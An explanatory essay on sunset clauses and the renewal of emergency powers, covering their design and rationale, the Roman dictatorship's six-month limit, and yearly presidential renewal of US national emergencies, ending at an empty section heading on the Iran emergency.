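# Sunset clauses and the periodic renewal of emergency powers

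## What a power that expires consists of

A sunset clause is a provision under which a law or power ends on a stated date unless someone renews it. Most statutes stay in force until a legislature repeals them. English parliaments were writing expiry dates into statutes by 1500, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) notes that by the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws. Legislators now attach sunset clauses to tax cuts, farm policy and telecommunications rules, but they are most disputed when they limit powers a government takes in a crisis.

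The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in about four days, is a convenient example. Among other things, it let ministers ban gatherings, and it let police, immigration officers and public health officers detain people they had reasonable grounds to suspect were infectious. The Act was set to expire after two years. Every six months, Members of Parliament (MPs) had to debate a motion that its temporary provisions "should not yet expire", and if they rejected the motion, ministers had 21 days to end the provisions. Ministers also had to report on the powers every two months.

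This was an ordinary statute that conferred unusual powers. Other countries, including Colombia and Madagascar, declared a state of emergency during the pandemic. This is a formal declaration, usually under the constitution, that lets a government depart from its normal rules for a time to deal with a crisis. Sri Lanka and Somalia used neither a statute of this kind nor a declaration, and relied on executive discretion without a clear basis in legislation. An expiry date has to be written into a legal text, such as a declaration or a statute.

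### The parts

The grant is the power itself, here the power to detain people or close an event. The clock is the rule that sets when the grant ends. It can be a plain date, as in the Sedition Act of 1798, which punished criticism of the US government and ran until 3 March 1801, when John Adams's presidency was ending. It can also be obscure, as in Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001, which set certain powers to expire at "the end of the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006". Molloy and colleagues doubt that the people affected could work out when that was. More rarely, the clock depends on results. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe a "conditional sunset", under which a law lapses unless, say, an evaluation finds that it worked.

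The holder is the person or body that exercises the power, and the renewer is the person or body whose act keeps it in force. The two roles overlapped under the Coronavirus Act. MPs voted every six months, but ministers, who held many of the powers, could also bring forward or delay the expiry date of any provision by regulation.

The default is what happens if the renewer does nothing. Gersen, a law professor, holds that this is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, since a legislature can always extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. In practice, though, the difference gives a large advantage to the outcome that needs no vote, because passing a bill takes time, votes and favours, while blocking one is comparatively easy.

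Another component is the information the renewer receives before deciding. For the Coronavirus Act, this was mainly the two-monthly reports. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, complained that these reports gave minimal detail and left out the effects on equality and human rights.

The last component is whatever remains after the power expires. The first federal bankruptcy statute in the United States, passed in 1800 for a term of about five years, let officials complete any bankruptcy commission issued before it expired. Lawyers call this kind of provision a savings clause. It keeps existing orders, cases or duties in force after the power behind them has gone. Some effects survive without one. *After the sunset*, an article on the residual effect of temporary legislation, argues that an expired law can keep influencing people's behaviour, even where that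 behaviour never depended on enforcement.

### Who has to act

Expiring powers come in four broad arrangements, and the differences lie mostly in who must do something for the power to continue.

Under a fixed term with no renewal, the power ends when the term does, and the grant contains no procedure for extending it. To keep the Sedition Act, for example, its supporters would have had to pass a new bill through both houses of Congress and get the president's signature. A fixed term doesn't prevent a willing legislature from granting the power again in this way.

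When legislators expect to return to the question, they provide for renewal by legislative vote. In the United States this usually means a reauthorization, a new act that extends the expiring power with or without changes. Elsewhere a resolution may be enough. In Canada, for example, both houses of parliament could extend the 2001 powers by resolution. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, a minister could postpone the expiry of one power by up to a year at a time, but only after each House had approved a draft of the order. Under an approval rule like this, the power ends unless the legislature votes to continue it.

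The holder of an emergency power can sometimes renew it without a vote. The US president keeps a national emergency in force for another year by issuing a continuation notice. The emergency would end without a notice, but a president who wants to keep the power can issue one.

Under the remaining arrangement, the power continues unless the legislature objects. A renewal can work this way under what the British Parliament calls the negative procedure, which ministers use to make many regulations. The measure becomes law after a set period unless the Commons or the Lords objects.

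A power expires by default both when a president must sign a notice to renew it and when a government must win two votes, but the work required is very different. Little can therefore be learned from a power's expiry date without also knowing who must renew it.

### Reasons for a sunset clause

The most common argument for sunset clauses is that they shift the burden of action. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, describes this as a change of presumption, in which a power ends unless somebody makes the case for it, rather than continuing unless somebody stops it. The change matters more in the United States than it might elsewhere because of the president's veto. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can take back a power only by passing a bill, which is subject to that veto, and an override takes two thirds of both houses.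 With a sunset clause, a majority in either house, or a determined minority in the Senate, can end the power by declining to renew it, and the president cannot veto that.

The same mechanism lets Congress change the terms of a power. Lauenroth's example is the 2001 law authorizing military force against those behind the September 11 attacks, which has no expiry date. An expiry date would have let Congress renew the law with a ban on using it against Iran, and the president would have had to accept the ban or lose the whole authority. Elbridge Gerry used the same reasoning in the First Congress, where he argued for an expiry date on the import duties because without one the president or a single house could block repeal.

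A sunset clause moves the legal burden onto those who want to keep a power. In practice, according to *Transplantation*, a book chapter on how counter-terrorist law develops, legislators who would let such a measure lapse have to show that the threat has gone, which hardly anyone can do. The political burden also moves only if legislators fear blame for keeping a power at least as much as blame for losing it.

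A second reason is that the legislature can reconsider a power when it knows more. In *Federalist 26*, Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, writing that it would oblige Congress to reconsider whether to keep an army and to vote on the matter in front of its constituents. Gersen adds that deciding in stages lets evidence accumulate between votes and gives the fear that distorts judgment just after an attack or disaster time to fade. He therefore thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks especially well.

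Kysar (2011), a legal scholar who has studied expiring tax provisions, argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. British practice gives this view some support. When the House of Lords debated renewing a set of anti-terrorism powers in 2003, four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. A Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to renew another anti-terrorism act for a further five years. The first six-monthly debate on the Coronavirus Act was allotted 90 minutes. A sunset clause therefore guarantees an occasion to review the powers, but someone has to arrange the review itself separately.

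Sunset clauses also make an emergency grant easier to accept. Opponents know they will get another chance to contest it, and can bet that a future stalemate will favor them. Gersen gives the simplest version in algebra. Let a law deliver a benefit *v* each year, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight people put on next year relative to this one. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ) today, and a law that runs for *n* years without renewal is worth *v*(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9 and a term of five years, the temporary law is worth about 41 percent as much as the permanent one, and the harm an opponent expects from it falls to the same percentage.

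The five-year figure assumes the law is never renewed. If the legislature renews it with probability *p* each time the term runs out, the value becomes the five-year figure divided by (1 − *p*δⁿ). At *p* = 0.9, this is already 87 percent of the value of a permanent law. When renewal is nearly automatic, an opponent who accepts an emergency power because it has an expiry date gets very little in return.

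### Reasons against

A law that may expire is hard to plan around. Underhill and Ayres cite renewable energy tax credits, whose expiry dates can deter the long-term investments they are meant to encourage. James Madison raised a broader form of this objection after Thomas Jefferson suggested to him in 1789 that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because no generation may bind the next. Madison replied that nobody could say where one generation ends and another begins, and that each approaching expiry would bring lobbying and instability.

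With security powers, the worry is that one will lapse by accident. Lauenroth concedes that Congress sometimes cannot get even a simple majority to fund the government, and that a similar failure over a surveillance power could do far more harm than closing national parks. He replies that, as a matter of democratic principle, a power without majority support ought to end. That answer is fair when a majority opposes the power, but weaker when most members favour renewal and cannot agree on which version to pass.

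Deadlines also give legislators bargaining power, because they can demand something from an interest group that stands to lose a favoured provision. Underhill and Ayres find Kysar persuasive on this point. The same leverage would have let Congress put its Iran condition to the president. Whether it is good or bad seems to depend on who uses it and for what. Expiry dates can also lower a law's projected cost. The US tax cuts of 2017 were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, against $2.2 trillion if none of them had expired, and critics said that Congress would probably extend them anyway.

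The most serious objection to the argument that sunset clauses make emergency laws more acceptable is that they will help bad laws pass as well as good ones. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel, whose work Underhill and Ayres summarize, sampled 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13 percent of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. The time limits may not explain this gap, since the bills that had them may differ in other ways, and sunset clauses did not raise support for laws overall in Underhill and Ayres's own experiment. Lauenroth rejects the objection, arguing that Congress overreacts to catastrophes with or without expiry dates, and cites the permanent authorizations of military force from 2001 and 2002. These show that Congress can overreach without a sunset clause, but they don't rule out that a sunset clause sometimes adds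 to the overreach.

### Telling a decision from a routine

A renewal is routine when it involves no new information, no realistic chance of refusal and no change of terms. Four signs suggest that a renewal is not routine.

One sign is that those renewing the power received new information before they voted. Lauenroth gives the example of the 2024 renewal of Section 702, a US law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The government needed votes, so it released more information about its use of the power than it ever had before. Another sign is that the terms changed, as they also did in that renewal. FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or attorney before searching the collected material for information about Americans.

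Whoever renews the power must also have been able to refuse, which is harder to establish. They must be independent of the power's holder, have time to consider the decision, and have a tolerable fallback. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary law lapsed, and on whether certain key legislators could accept that policy. A legislature may therefore keep renewing a power it dislikes because the permanent policy is worse.

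The fourth sign, and the clearest proof that refusal was possible, is that some grants ended. Maryland's assembly passed a temporary law on the payment of land rents in 1717 and re-enacted it repeatedly until 1733, when the lower house refused. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. But an ending is weaker evidence if negotiators ran out of time or if nobody lost anything by it. American states passed sunset laws in the 1970s to weed out agencies and regulations, but Gersen quotes the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi as saying that only trivial regulations went, and that those would probably have gone anyway.

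A high renewal rate does not by itself show that a sunset clause has failed, because a legislature would also renew a justified power. John Finn, whose international study Molloy and colleagues draw on, found that anti-terrorism laws with sunset clauses very rarely expire, but he warned against judging the clauses by counting repeals. Suppose a careful legislature would find a power worth keeping nineteen times in twenty. If each vote were independent, it would renew the power ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time. A legislature that renewed without any review would do so every time, so ten straight renewals barely help to distinguish the two. If the power deserved to continue only two times in three, the careful legislature would renew it ten times in a row less than 2 percent of the time, and the same record would be strong evidence that a legislature was not reviewing the power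 carefully. Interpreting the count therefore requires a view of how often the power ought to end. That view is easy to form for a pandemic or a flood, because people can see when the crisis has passed, but nobody can say when the threat of terrorism has ended.

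## The six-month limit on Roman dictators

The Roman dictatorship is the standard historical example of an emergency power with a time limit. In the Roman Republic, an official could name a dictator to deal with one problem, usually a war. By tradition, the dictator served for six months at most. There was no procedure for renewing the term, so the power ended by default. Most dictators resigned well before the six months were up, because their task, such as fighting a battle or holding an election, usually had a clear end.

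Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 dictatorships held by roughly 70 men between 501 and 202 BC, or about one every three or four years. Nobody then held the office for some 120 years, until the generals Sulla and Caesar revived it in a very different form.

### From appointment to resignation

Rome normally had two consuls, who served for one year as heads of government and commanders of the army. Each could veto the other. This guarded against a new king, but it could also prevent the city from acting fast when it had to. In a crisis the Senate, a council made up mostly of former officials, advised the consuls to name a dictator. The advice was not binding, but Devereaux finds only one refusal, in 431 BC, and other officials then made the consuls give way.

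A consul could name anyone dictator except himself. After Publius Claudius Pulcher, consul in 249 BC, failed in command, the Senate asked him to name a dictator, and he was so angry that he named his freed slave. The man had to resign, but the appointment was valid and his name went onto the official list. Consuls named dictators at night. Livy writes in his history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, that a delegation in about 310 BC asked the consul Fabius to name Lucius Papirius Cursor, whom Fabius disliked. Fabius stared at the ground, left without a word, and named Papirius at midnight. After the naming, an assembly might confirm a consul's choice, though Devereaux knows of no case in which it refused.

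Every dictator had a stated task, called the *causa*. The most common was a military campaign. Other dictators held elections while both consuls were away, put down unrest, or hammered a ritual nail into the temple of Jupiter to ward off plague. In 216 BC, after Hannibal's army had killed many senators at the battle of Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator to fill the Senate's empty seats. He declined to expel any sitting senator, saying he had no authority to do so, and resigned as soon as he had enrolled the new ones.

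A dictator outranked every other official in matters concerning his task. Outside the city, 24 attendants walked before him carrying bundles of rods, twice as many as a consul had. He chose a deputy, called the master of the horse. But the consuls and other officials stayed in office, and he could only propose laws to an assembly, not make them by decree. He also needed permission to ride a horse on campaign. One explanation Plutarch gives in *Life of Fabius Maximus* is that the Romans wanted a man with a tyrant's powers to depend on the people in at least one respect.

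A dictator left office by resigning. The most famous was Cincinnatus, who is said to have beaten an enemy army and resigned after 15 days in 458 BC. He, or perhaps a relative, was dictator in 439 BC and resigned after 21 days. Devereaux considers this speed exceptional but early resignation normal. The term was too short to be worth serving in full, and a man gained more standing by solving the problem and leaving conspicuously early.

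### How far to trust Livy

Livy, the main source for most of these stories, wrote in the 20s BC, about four centuries after Cincinnatus. He admitted that early written records were few and that nearly all had burned. By the time Romans began to write their own history, around 200 BC, dictators no longer commanded armies. White (2017) argues that Livy and other ancient authors shaped early episodes into forms their audiences would accept. The story of Cincinnatus is therefore better evidence of what later Romans expected from a dictator than of what happened in 458 BC.

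The doubts matter most for dictators who supposedly served more than six months. In Livy's account, the Romans would not let Marcus Furius Camillus resign until the year was out, because they needed him after the Gauls had sacked the city in about 390 BC. If true, this would be a clear case of others extending a dictator's term. But the historian Timothy Cornell, quoted in Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, thinks only the first of Camillus's five recorded dictatorships, which came before the sack, has any serious claim to be historical.

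The "dictator years" are more doubtful still. An official list of magistrates, carved under Augustus, included four years (333, 324, 309 and 301 BC by the conventional dating) in which a dictator supposedly governed without consuls. Livy omits these years, and Cornell calls them "a blatant antiquarian fabrication". The historian Andrew Drummond traced their first reasonably certain appearance to a chronology that Cicero's friend Atticus wrote in 47 BC. Caesar was then in the middle of a long dictatorship or had just finished it, and Drummond suspected a political motive. Key to Umbria also suggests that someone may have invented the years to justify Sulla. Either man could have used them as precedents for a long dictatorship.

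### Whether six months was a rule

According to Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century scholar whose account of the Roman constitution still shapes textbooks, a dictator's power ended after six months or when the consul who had named him left office, whichever came first. Devereaux also treats the six-month limit as firm.

Marc de Wilde, a Dutch legal historian, disagrees. Van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship* reports de Wilde's finding that six of 94 recorded dictators went well past six months, and that no ancient source mentions a dispute about it. If those six include the four dictator years and Camillus's long term, which make five cases, little good evidence of overrunning is left. The lack of recorded disputes doesn't prove much either, because the sources preserve so little.

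Mark Wilson's *Dictator* (2021), the most thorough recent history of the office, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Livy and the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus both mention a six-month limit for the first dictators. Wilson accepts that the limit may have bound them, but thinks it soon fell out of use because they set a stricter example by resigning as soon as they had finished their tasks. Among 66 cases, he finds only one dictator who tried to stay in office after his task was done. He also argues that Sulla would not have broken a six-month rule, since that could have invalidated everything he did as dictator. This is less convincing, because Sulla took office under a special law that set no term, and he could have relied on it to override any older rule.

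Whether or not the limit was law, it can seldom have made a dictator leave, since few would have reached the sixth month if they resigned when their work was done. The limit may not have begun as a safeguard against tyranny. Ridley, a historian of Rome, records two older explanations. One is that six months was the length of a campaigning season, and the other is that Rome and its Latin allies took turns commanding their joint army.

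### Why dictators left

A custom of resigning when the task is done lets the holder judge when that is, but in Rome other people could also judge this and act on their judgment. The best example is Lucius Manlius Imperiosus, who became dictator in 363 BC, during a plague, to drive the nail into the temple wall. According to Livy, Manlius wanted to command in a war against the Hernici, a neighbouring people, and began conscripting men harshly. The tribunes of the plebs, whom the common people elected to protect them and who could block other officials, all opposed him. He resigned, but Livy leaves open whether he did so willingly.

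The next year a tribune prosecuted Manlius for the harsh conscription and for banishing his son to the country. In the ancient summary of Livy, the son walked into the tribune's bedroom with a drawn sword and made him swear to drop the case. That ending sounds like legend, but the rest shows how Romans thought a dictator could be held to his task.

A consul had to name the dictator and could not name himself, so an ambitious man could not start his own dictatorship. The narrow task made overstaying easy to see, because once Manlius had driven the nail into the wall, he had no further reason to hold office. The tribunes did not owe their positions to him, and he could expect to answer for his conduct as a private citizen within months. Devereaux adds that a dictator commanded a militia of citizens, who were unlikely to become more loyal to him than to Rome in half a year.

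These checks were weaker while a dictator kept to his assigned task. Livy says that Papirius, during an earlier dictatorship in about 325 BC, ordered the arrest of his master of the horse for disobedience and persisted when the whole Senate pleaded with him to relent. The other officials had a much stronger case against a dictator who went beyond his task.

*The Tale of the Censors' Revenge Against Mamercus Aemilius* (The Historian's Hut, 2020) retells the story of a man who became dictator in 434 BC and found no war to fight. He instead cut the term of the censors, the officials who kept the citizen rolls, from five years to eighteen months, and then resigned. The censors were still in office and took a harsh revenge on him. His reform outlasted his dictatorship, which shows that a temporary officeholder can make permanent changes.

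Historians who doubt the six-month rule put more weight on trust. De Wilde (2012), in *The Dictator's Trust*, argues that moral and religious norms, above all *fides* (the duty to be worthy of trust), restrained dictators as much as formal rules did. Díaz Fernández (2023), in his review *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator*, describes a chain of trust in Wilson's account. The Senate and people trusted the consul to choose well, the consul trusted his choice, and everyone trusted the dictator to resign. But much of the evidence for *fides* comes from moral tales. In one, a schoolmaster in a besieged town offers his pupils to Camillus as hostages, and Camillus has the children whip their teacher home. Such stories show that Romans admired good faith, but they do not show that it made dictators resign.

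Devereaux points out that none of the 85 or so early dictators seized the state, which is the strongest fact in the office's favour. But many of them had tasks that gave them little chance to do so. During the two great wars with Carthage alone, about twenty served only to hold elections. Considerably fewer than 85 commanded an army in a real crisis and so could have been dangerous.

### The decemvirs and extended commands

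Roman tradition also had a story of a time limit that failed. In 451 BC, it was said, the Romans suspended the consuls and tribunes and gave ten men, the decemvirs, a year to write down the laws. Citizens could not appeal against their decisions. A second board of ten followed, and its members stayed in office after their year ended. They lost power in 449 BC, after soldiers and common people left the city in protest. Historians doubt much of this story too. In the Roman account, the decemvirs had a set task and a fixed term, as a dictator did, but no other official remained in place to block them or to hold an election for their successors.

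Ordinary commands lost their limits less dramatically. In 327 BC the consul Quintus Publilius Philo was besieging a Greek city near Naples as his year in office ran out. According to Livy, the people voted that he should continue in place of a consul until the war with the Greeks was over. The Romans called such an extension *prorogatio*. Extending his command was sensible, since replacing a general mid-siege is wasteful. But the command now ended with the war instead of on a fixed date, and Publilius had a large say in when the war ended.

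As Rome's wars moved overseas, extensions became common and ordinary offices lasted much longer. A governor with an extended command was far from the city, and van den Berge notes that he faced almost none of the usual checks inside his province. Rome then had little need of dictators, and the office, which had a reputation for absolute power, fell out of use. Díaz Fernández observes that apparently nobody called for a dictator even when the rebel slave Spartacus threatened the city in the 70s BC.

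Gaius Marius held commands continuously from 107 to 100 BC. Sulla led the same army from 87 to 83 BC. Caesar commanded in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC under a five-year grant that a second law extended. These renewals usually had a military reason, and not all were routine, since politicians fought over the best commands. But by then, ending a command had become dangerous. When Sulla's enemies took away his command in 88 BC, he marched on Rome. Caesar did the same in 49 BC, after the Senate told him to give up his army. The Romans could still refuse to extend a command, but a general whose soldiers had served under him for years could ignore the refusal.

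### Sulla and Caesar

By late 82 BC Sulla had won a civil war, one consul was dead, and the other had fled to Sicily. The customary remedy was an *interrex*, an official who served for five days and could only hold elections. Sulla had the Senate choose one, then made him propose a law appointing Sulla dictator "for reforming the constitution of the Republic", a task no earlier dictator had been given. Sulla's troops were killing thousands of his opponents, and the assembly voted as he wished. The law set no end date. It also let him legislate by decree, and the tribunes could no longer block him.

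Sulla's dictatorship had almost none of the old office's restraints. Another official technically proposed his appointment but had no real choice. His task was so broad that nobody else could say when he had completed it. Only the practice of resigning survived, as Sulla gave up the office by about 79 BC and later retired. Wilson therefore places him closer to the early dictators than most historians do, while Devereaux sees a new office under an old name. Wilson has a point about how Sulla left, but Sulla alone decided to leave.

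Caesar's first dictatorships had end dates. In 49 BC, an official named Marcus Aemilius Lepidus put forward the law that made him dictator, and he held the office for eleven days, long enough to run elections. He became dictator again for about a year in 48 BC, for ten years in 46 BC, and for life in early 44 BC. These longer terms are the usual reconstruction, though Devereaux supposes that Caesar renewed the office every six months until he became dictator for life. The end dates didn't restrain him because no assembly could refuse a man who had conquered the city. He was in effect renewing his own power, as a US president legally can with a national emergency.

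Dropping the end date in 44 BC therefore made little practical difference to Caesar's power, but it had a large political effect. Devereaux thinks many of Caesar's supporters in the Senate had hoped he would eventually resign, as Sulla had, and that the title ended that hope. Senators killed him within about two months, on 15 March. Although nobody could have enforced the end date, it had apparently helped to keep his colleagues patient. Wilson cautions that *perpetuus* can mean "uninterrupted" as well as "for life", and that Caesar might have meant to step down at some point. Caesar's ally Mark Antony soon carried a law abolishing the dictatorship, with death as the penalty for proposing or accepting it. Augustus turned the office down in 22 BC, having found other ways to hold the same power.

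### The Roman model in political theory

Niccolò Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, set the pattern for later admirers of the dictatorship. He held that the office had done Rome good and blamed Rome's ruin on ambitious generals with loyal armies. A true dictator, in his view, served for a set time and could not undo the city's institutions. He thought the decemvirs had become tyrants when dictators had not because the Romans kept the consuls, tribunes and Senate in place under a dictator, but gave up the consuls and tribunes for the decemvirs. These checks explain more than the length of the term does, since consuls had the same one-year term as the decemvirs and normally left on time.

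Jean-Jacques Rousseau put more weight on the time limit, arguing in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a dictator's term should be very short and that nobody should be able to prolong it. He thought six months gave a Roman dictator time to deal with the emergency but not to plan anything else, whereas a longer term might have tempted him to extend it, as the decemvirs had extended theirs. This is a good argument for short terms in general, but it is less reliable as a description of Rome because, as van den Berge notes, the six-month rule appears only a few times in the ancient sources.

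In his 1921 book on dictatorship, Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, used Rome to distinguish two kinds of dictator. A "commissarial" dictator sets the constitution aside temporarily to save it, while a "sovereign" dictator uses his power to create a new one. The early Roman dictators were commissarial, but Sulla's instruction to reform the constitution brought him closer to the sovereign kind. In 1922 Schmitt went further and described the state of exception, a crisis so extreme that the government acts outside the law altogether. Lazar (2009), in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship*, objects that this divides power too neatly between law and the will of one man, because informal limits and other institutions restrain a ruler even under extreme emergency powers. The tribunes' treatment of Manlius, if Livy's account is correct, is an example of such restraint.

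In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter called the Roman office "the most unique and successful constitutional emergency institution in all recorded history". One of his conditions for modern emergency government was that the people who will hold the power should not decide when it begins or ends. Rome met the requirement about the beginning, since a consul could not name himself dictator, but it did not strictly meet the one about the end, because a dictator normally decided for himself that he had finished.

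Van den Berge objects that this tradition turns Roman habits into constitutional rules, and he criticises the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman for repeating the claim that rigid formal limits controlled dictators. The supposed ban on changing the constitution is as doubtful as the six-month limit, since Lazar lists seven dictators who passed laws that significantly altered the structure of government. A state that copies the six-month term from Rome would be copying one of the features with the least evidence behind it.

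Van den Berge still thinks Rome offers a lesson. He rejects the legal theorist Oren Gross's view that officials may sometimes have to step outside the law in an emergency, and argues that shared principles of justice can bind a government even when it has to override formal rules. This may idealize Rome in a different way, because the evidence for those principles comes from the same late, moralizing authors. Roman restraint also depended on a small governing class whose members knew one another and competed for the same honours. A modern legislature cannot create that kind of social pressure by passing a law, even though it can easily write an end date into a statute.

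## Yearly renewal of national emergencies by the US president

By declaring a national emergency, the US president activates special powers that Congress has written into statutes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2019) counts 123 of these statutes. The president both holds these powers and renews them by a yearly notice. The oldest emergency still in force dates from 1979, and most of the others are the legal basis for economic sanctions.

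### Four emergencies that nobody had ended

In 1971 Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland proposed that Congress study what would happen if it ended the national emergency President Truman had declared during the Korean War, then thought to be the only one in force. The Vietnam War and the US incursion into Cambodia had made many senators uneasy about how much a president could do without Congress.

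A Senate special committee began work in January 1973 and soon found four national emergencies still in effect. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) lists them. Franklin Roosevelt declared the first on 9 March 1933 to deal with the banking crisis, and Harry Truman declared the second on 16 December 1950. Richard Nixon declared the other two, on 23 March 1970 over a postal strike and on 15 August 1971 to restrict currency dealings and foreign trade.

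Accounts differ on the date of the bank emergency, even within the committee's own working paper. *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973) gives 9 March in its foreword, but elsewhere refers to a proclamation of 5 March and to a declaration just after Roosevelt's inauguration on 4 March. The dates probably differ because Roosevelt acted first and Congress approved his actions later, through the Emergency Banking Act of 9 March.

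Together the four declarations gave force to 470 provisions of federal law, some of which let a president seize property or control transport and communications. Nobody in government had a complete list, so committee staff searched for words such as "invasion" and "insurrection" in computer tapes of the US Code held at a military site in Colorado, and checked the results by hand. Presidents still used some of the old powers. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson used authority from the 1933 banking legislation to restrict American companies' investments abroad.

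These emergencies had no end date and continued without renewal until somebody ended them, and the country had been under emergency rule for more than 40 years. George Slater, in *The National Emergencies Act of 1976*, compared national emergencies to small wars in distant countries, which are easier to enter than to leave.

### How the expiry rule entered the Act

The committee's first bill, in August 1974, would have ended states of emergency automatically. That October a compromise with the administration replaced the automatic ending with a review by Congress every six months. The Senate passed the bill, but the House did not reach it before the session closed. When the House took up a new version on 4 September 1975, Representative Spark Matsunaga proposed from the floor that an emergency should end automatically if the executive failed to renew it publicly. The House accepted his amendment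 and passed the bill by 388 votes to 5.

Matsunaga's rule restored an expiry date but let the president renew the emergency. This was hard to reconcile with the committee's guiding principle, which came from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson argued that a country can have emergency powers and stay free only if someone other than the executive using them controls them. Clinton Rossiter had called for much the same thing in 1948. The drafters could accept renewal by the president more easily because they expected Congress to be the main check, through the six-month review and a termination resolution that the president could not veto at that time.

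*Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an article in the news publication The Preamble (2025), argues that the Act's framers did not expect each president to simply renew the emergencies already in force. The legislative history makes this plausible, because the renewal rule was added late to a bill whose drafters were relying on something else.

The *National Emergencies Act*, which became law on 14 September 1976, also ended all powers based on the four old emergencies, with effect two years later. The delay gave government departments time to ask for any permanent legislation they needed. But the Act exempted several statutes, including section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the legal basis for Roosevelt's banking measures and Johnson's investment controls.

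In 1977 Congress passed a related law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate many kinds of economic transaction after declaring a national emergency. Casey and Rennack (2024) write in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, that IEEPA is now at the centre of US sanctions policy.

### What the president has to do each year

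A national emergency ends on each anniversary of its declaration unless the president renews it. To renew it, the president must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and send it to Congress during the 90 days before the anniversary. The notice must state that the emergency "is to continue in effect after such anniversary". For an emergency declared on 15 March, the 90-day period begins in mid-December.

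The Act requires nothing else in the notice. The president need not give reasons, report what the powers have achieved or show that the original threat still exists, and can renew an emergency any number of times. The Act also does not define an emergency, so it sets no legal standard that a renewal must meet. A separate section requires the president to report to Congress on the government's spending under each emergency for every six-month period, but not on whether the emergency is still needed.

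Presidents often sign the notices in batches. On 24 March 2026 Donald Trump renewed the emergencies concerning South Sudan, Russia, foreign cyberattacks and the US trade deficit, and all four notices appeared in the same issue of the *Federal Register*. Officials may review each sanctions programme carefully before a notice goes out, but the Act does not require them to publish the result.

Renewing an emergency does little to commit the next president to it. Trump renewed his first southern border emergency on 15 January 2021, a month before its anniversary, and Joe Biden ended it five days later on taking office. Biden renewed an emergency over violence in the West Bank on 14 January 2025, and Trump ended it six days later. Both emergencies ended because the new president had different policies, not because an anniversary had arrived. Outgoing presidents presumably renew early so that nothing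 expires during their successors' first weeks.

### How many emergencies there are

The fullest public record is *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The edition of 24 June 2026 has 91 entries. Fifty-one emergencies were in force at that date, counting those less than a year old and those covered by a continuation notice. For four of these, all from early 2025, the renewal is missing from the list but recorded in the Federal Register (2026).

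Presidents revoked or terminated 32 of the other 40 emergencies, and a joint resolution of Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. One expired under the anniversary rule. The remaining six have no recorded ending or renewal.

| Age on 24 June 2026 | Number in force | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years or more | 5 | Iran (1979), weapons of mass destruction (1994) |
| 20 to 29 years | 7 | September 11 attacks (2001), Belarus (2006) |
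| 10 to 19 years | 12 | North Korea (2008), Ukraine (2014) |
| 5 to 9 years | 10 | Foreign interference in elections (2018), Hong Kong (2020) |
| 1 to 4 years | 14 | Afghan central bank assets (2022), energy (2025) |
| Under 1 year | 3 | Brazil (2025), Cuba (2026) |

The median emergency was nearly eight years old, and 24 of the 51 had lasted at least ten years. Together, the 51 emergencies had passed almost 600 anniversaries, each requiring a renewal.

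Published totals differ partly because they are for different dates. Casey and Wilhelm (2022), also of Congress's research service, counted 40 ongoing emergencies on 1 April 2022, and the rule used here gives the same figure for that day. The Preamble reported 48 in August 2025, two fewer than this rule gives. UCF Global Perspectives' *Understanding Emergency Declarations* (2025) gives 89 because it counts every declaration since 1976, including those that have ended.

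What counts as a declaration is also debatable. The Brennan Center at first left a 2005 proclamation about Hurricane Katrina off its list because the proclamation did not cite the National Emergencies Act, but later added it because the order revoking it did. Three of the 2025 entries are tariff orders aimed at Canada, Mexico and China. According to the notice that renewed them, each either declared an emergency or expanded the scope of an existing one. Counting all three as expansions would reduce the number of emergencies in force to 48.

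The number of endings also overstates how many emergencies ended outright. In eleven of the 32 cases, the order that ended one emergency also declared, widened or amended another on a related subject. An order of November 1994, for example, replaced two emergencies on weapons proliferation with a broader one, which is still in force. Others ended outright, such as those for South Africa in 1991 and Burundi in 2021.

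Most emergencies rest on IEEPA. The Brennan Center marks only three of the 51 as not involving it, which gives IEEPA a share of 94 percent, close to the 37 out of 40 that Casey and Wilhelm found in 2022. The true share may be slightly lower, because the three do not include the 2025 border emergency or the energy emergency. According to the border emergency's renewal notice, the president declared it under the National Emergencies Act, and IEEPA appears in the notice only in connection with the related orders. The recent measures listed under the energy emergency use a law on defence production. Counting those two as non-IEEPA emergencies would lower the share to 90 percent.

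### The Iran emergency and the wording of the notices

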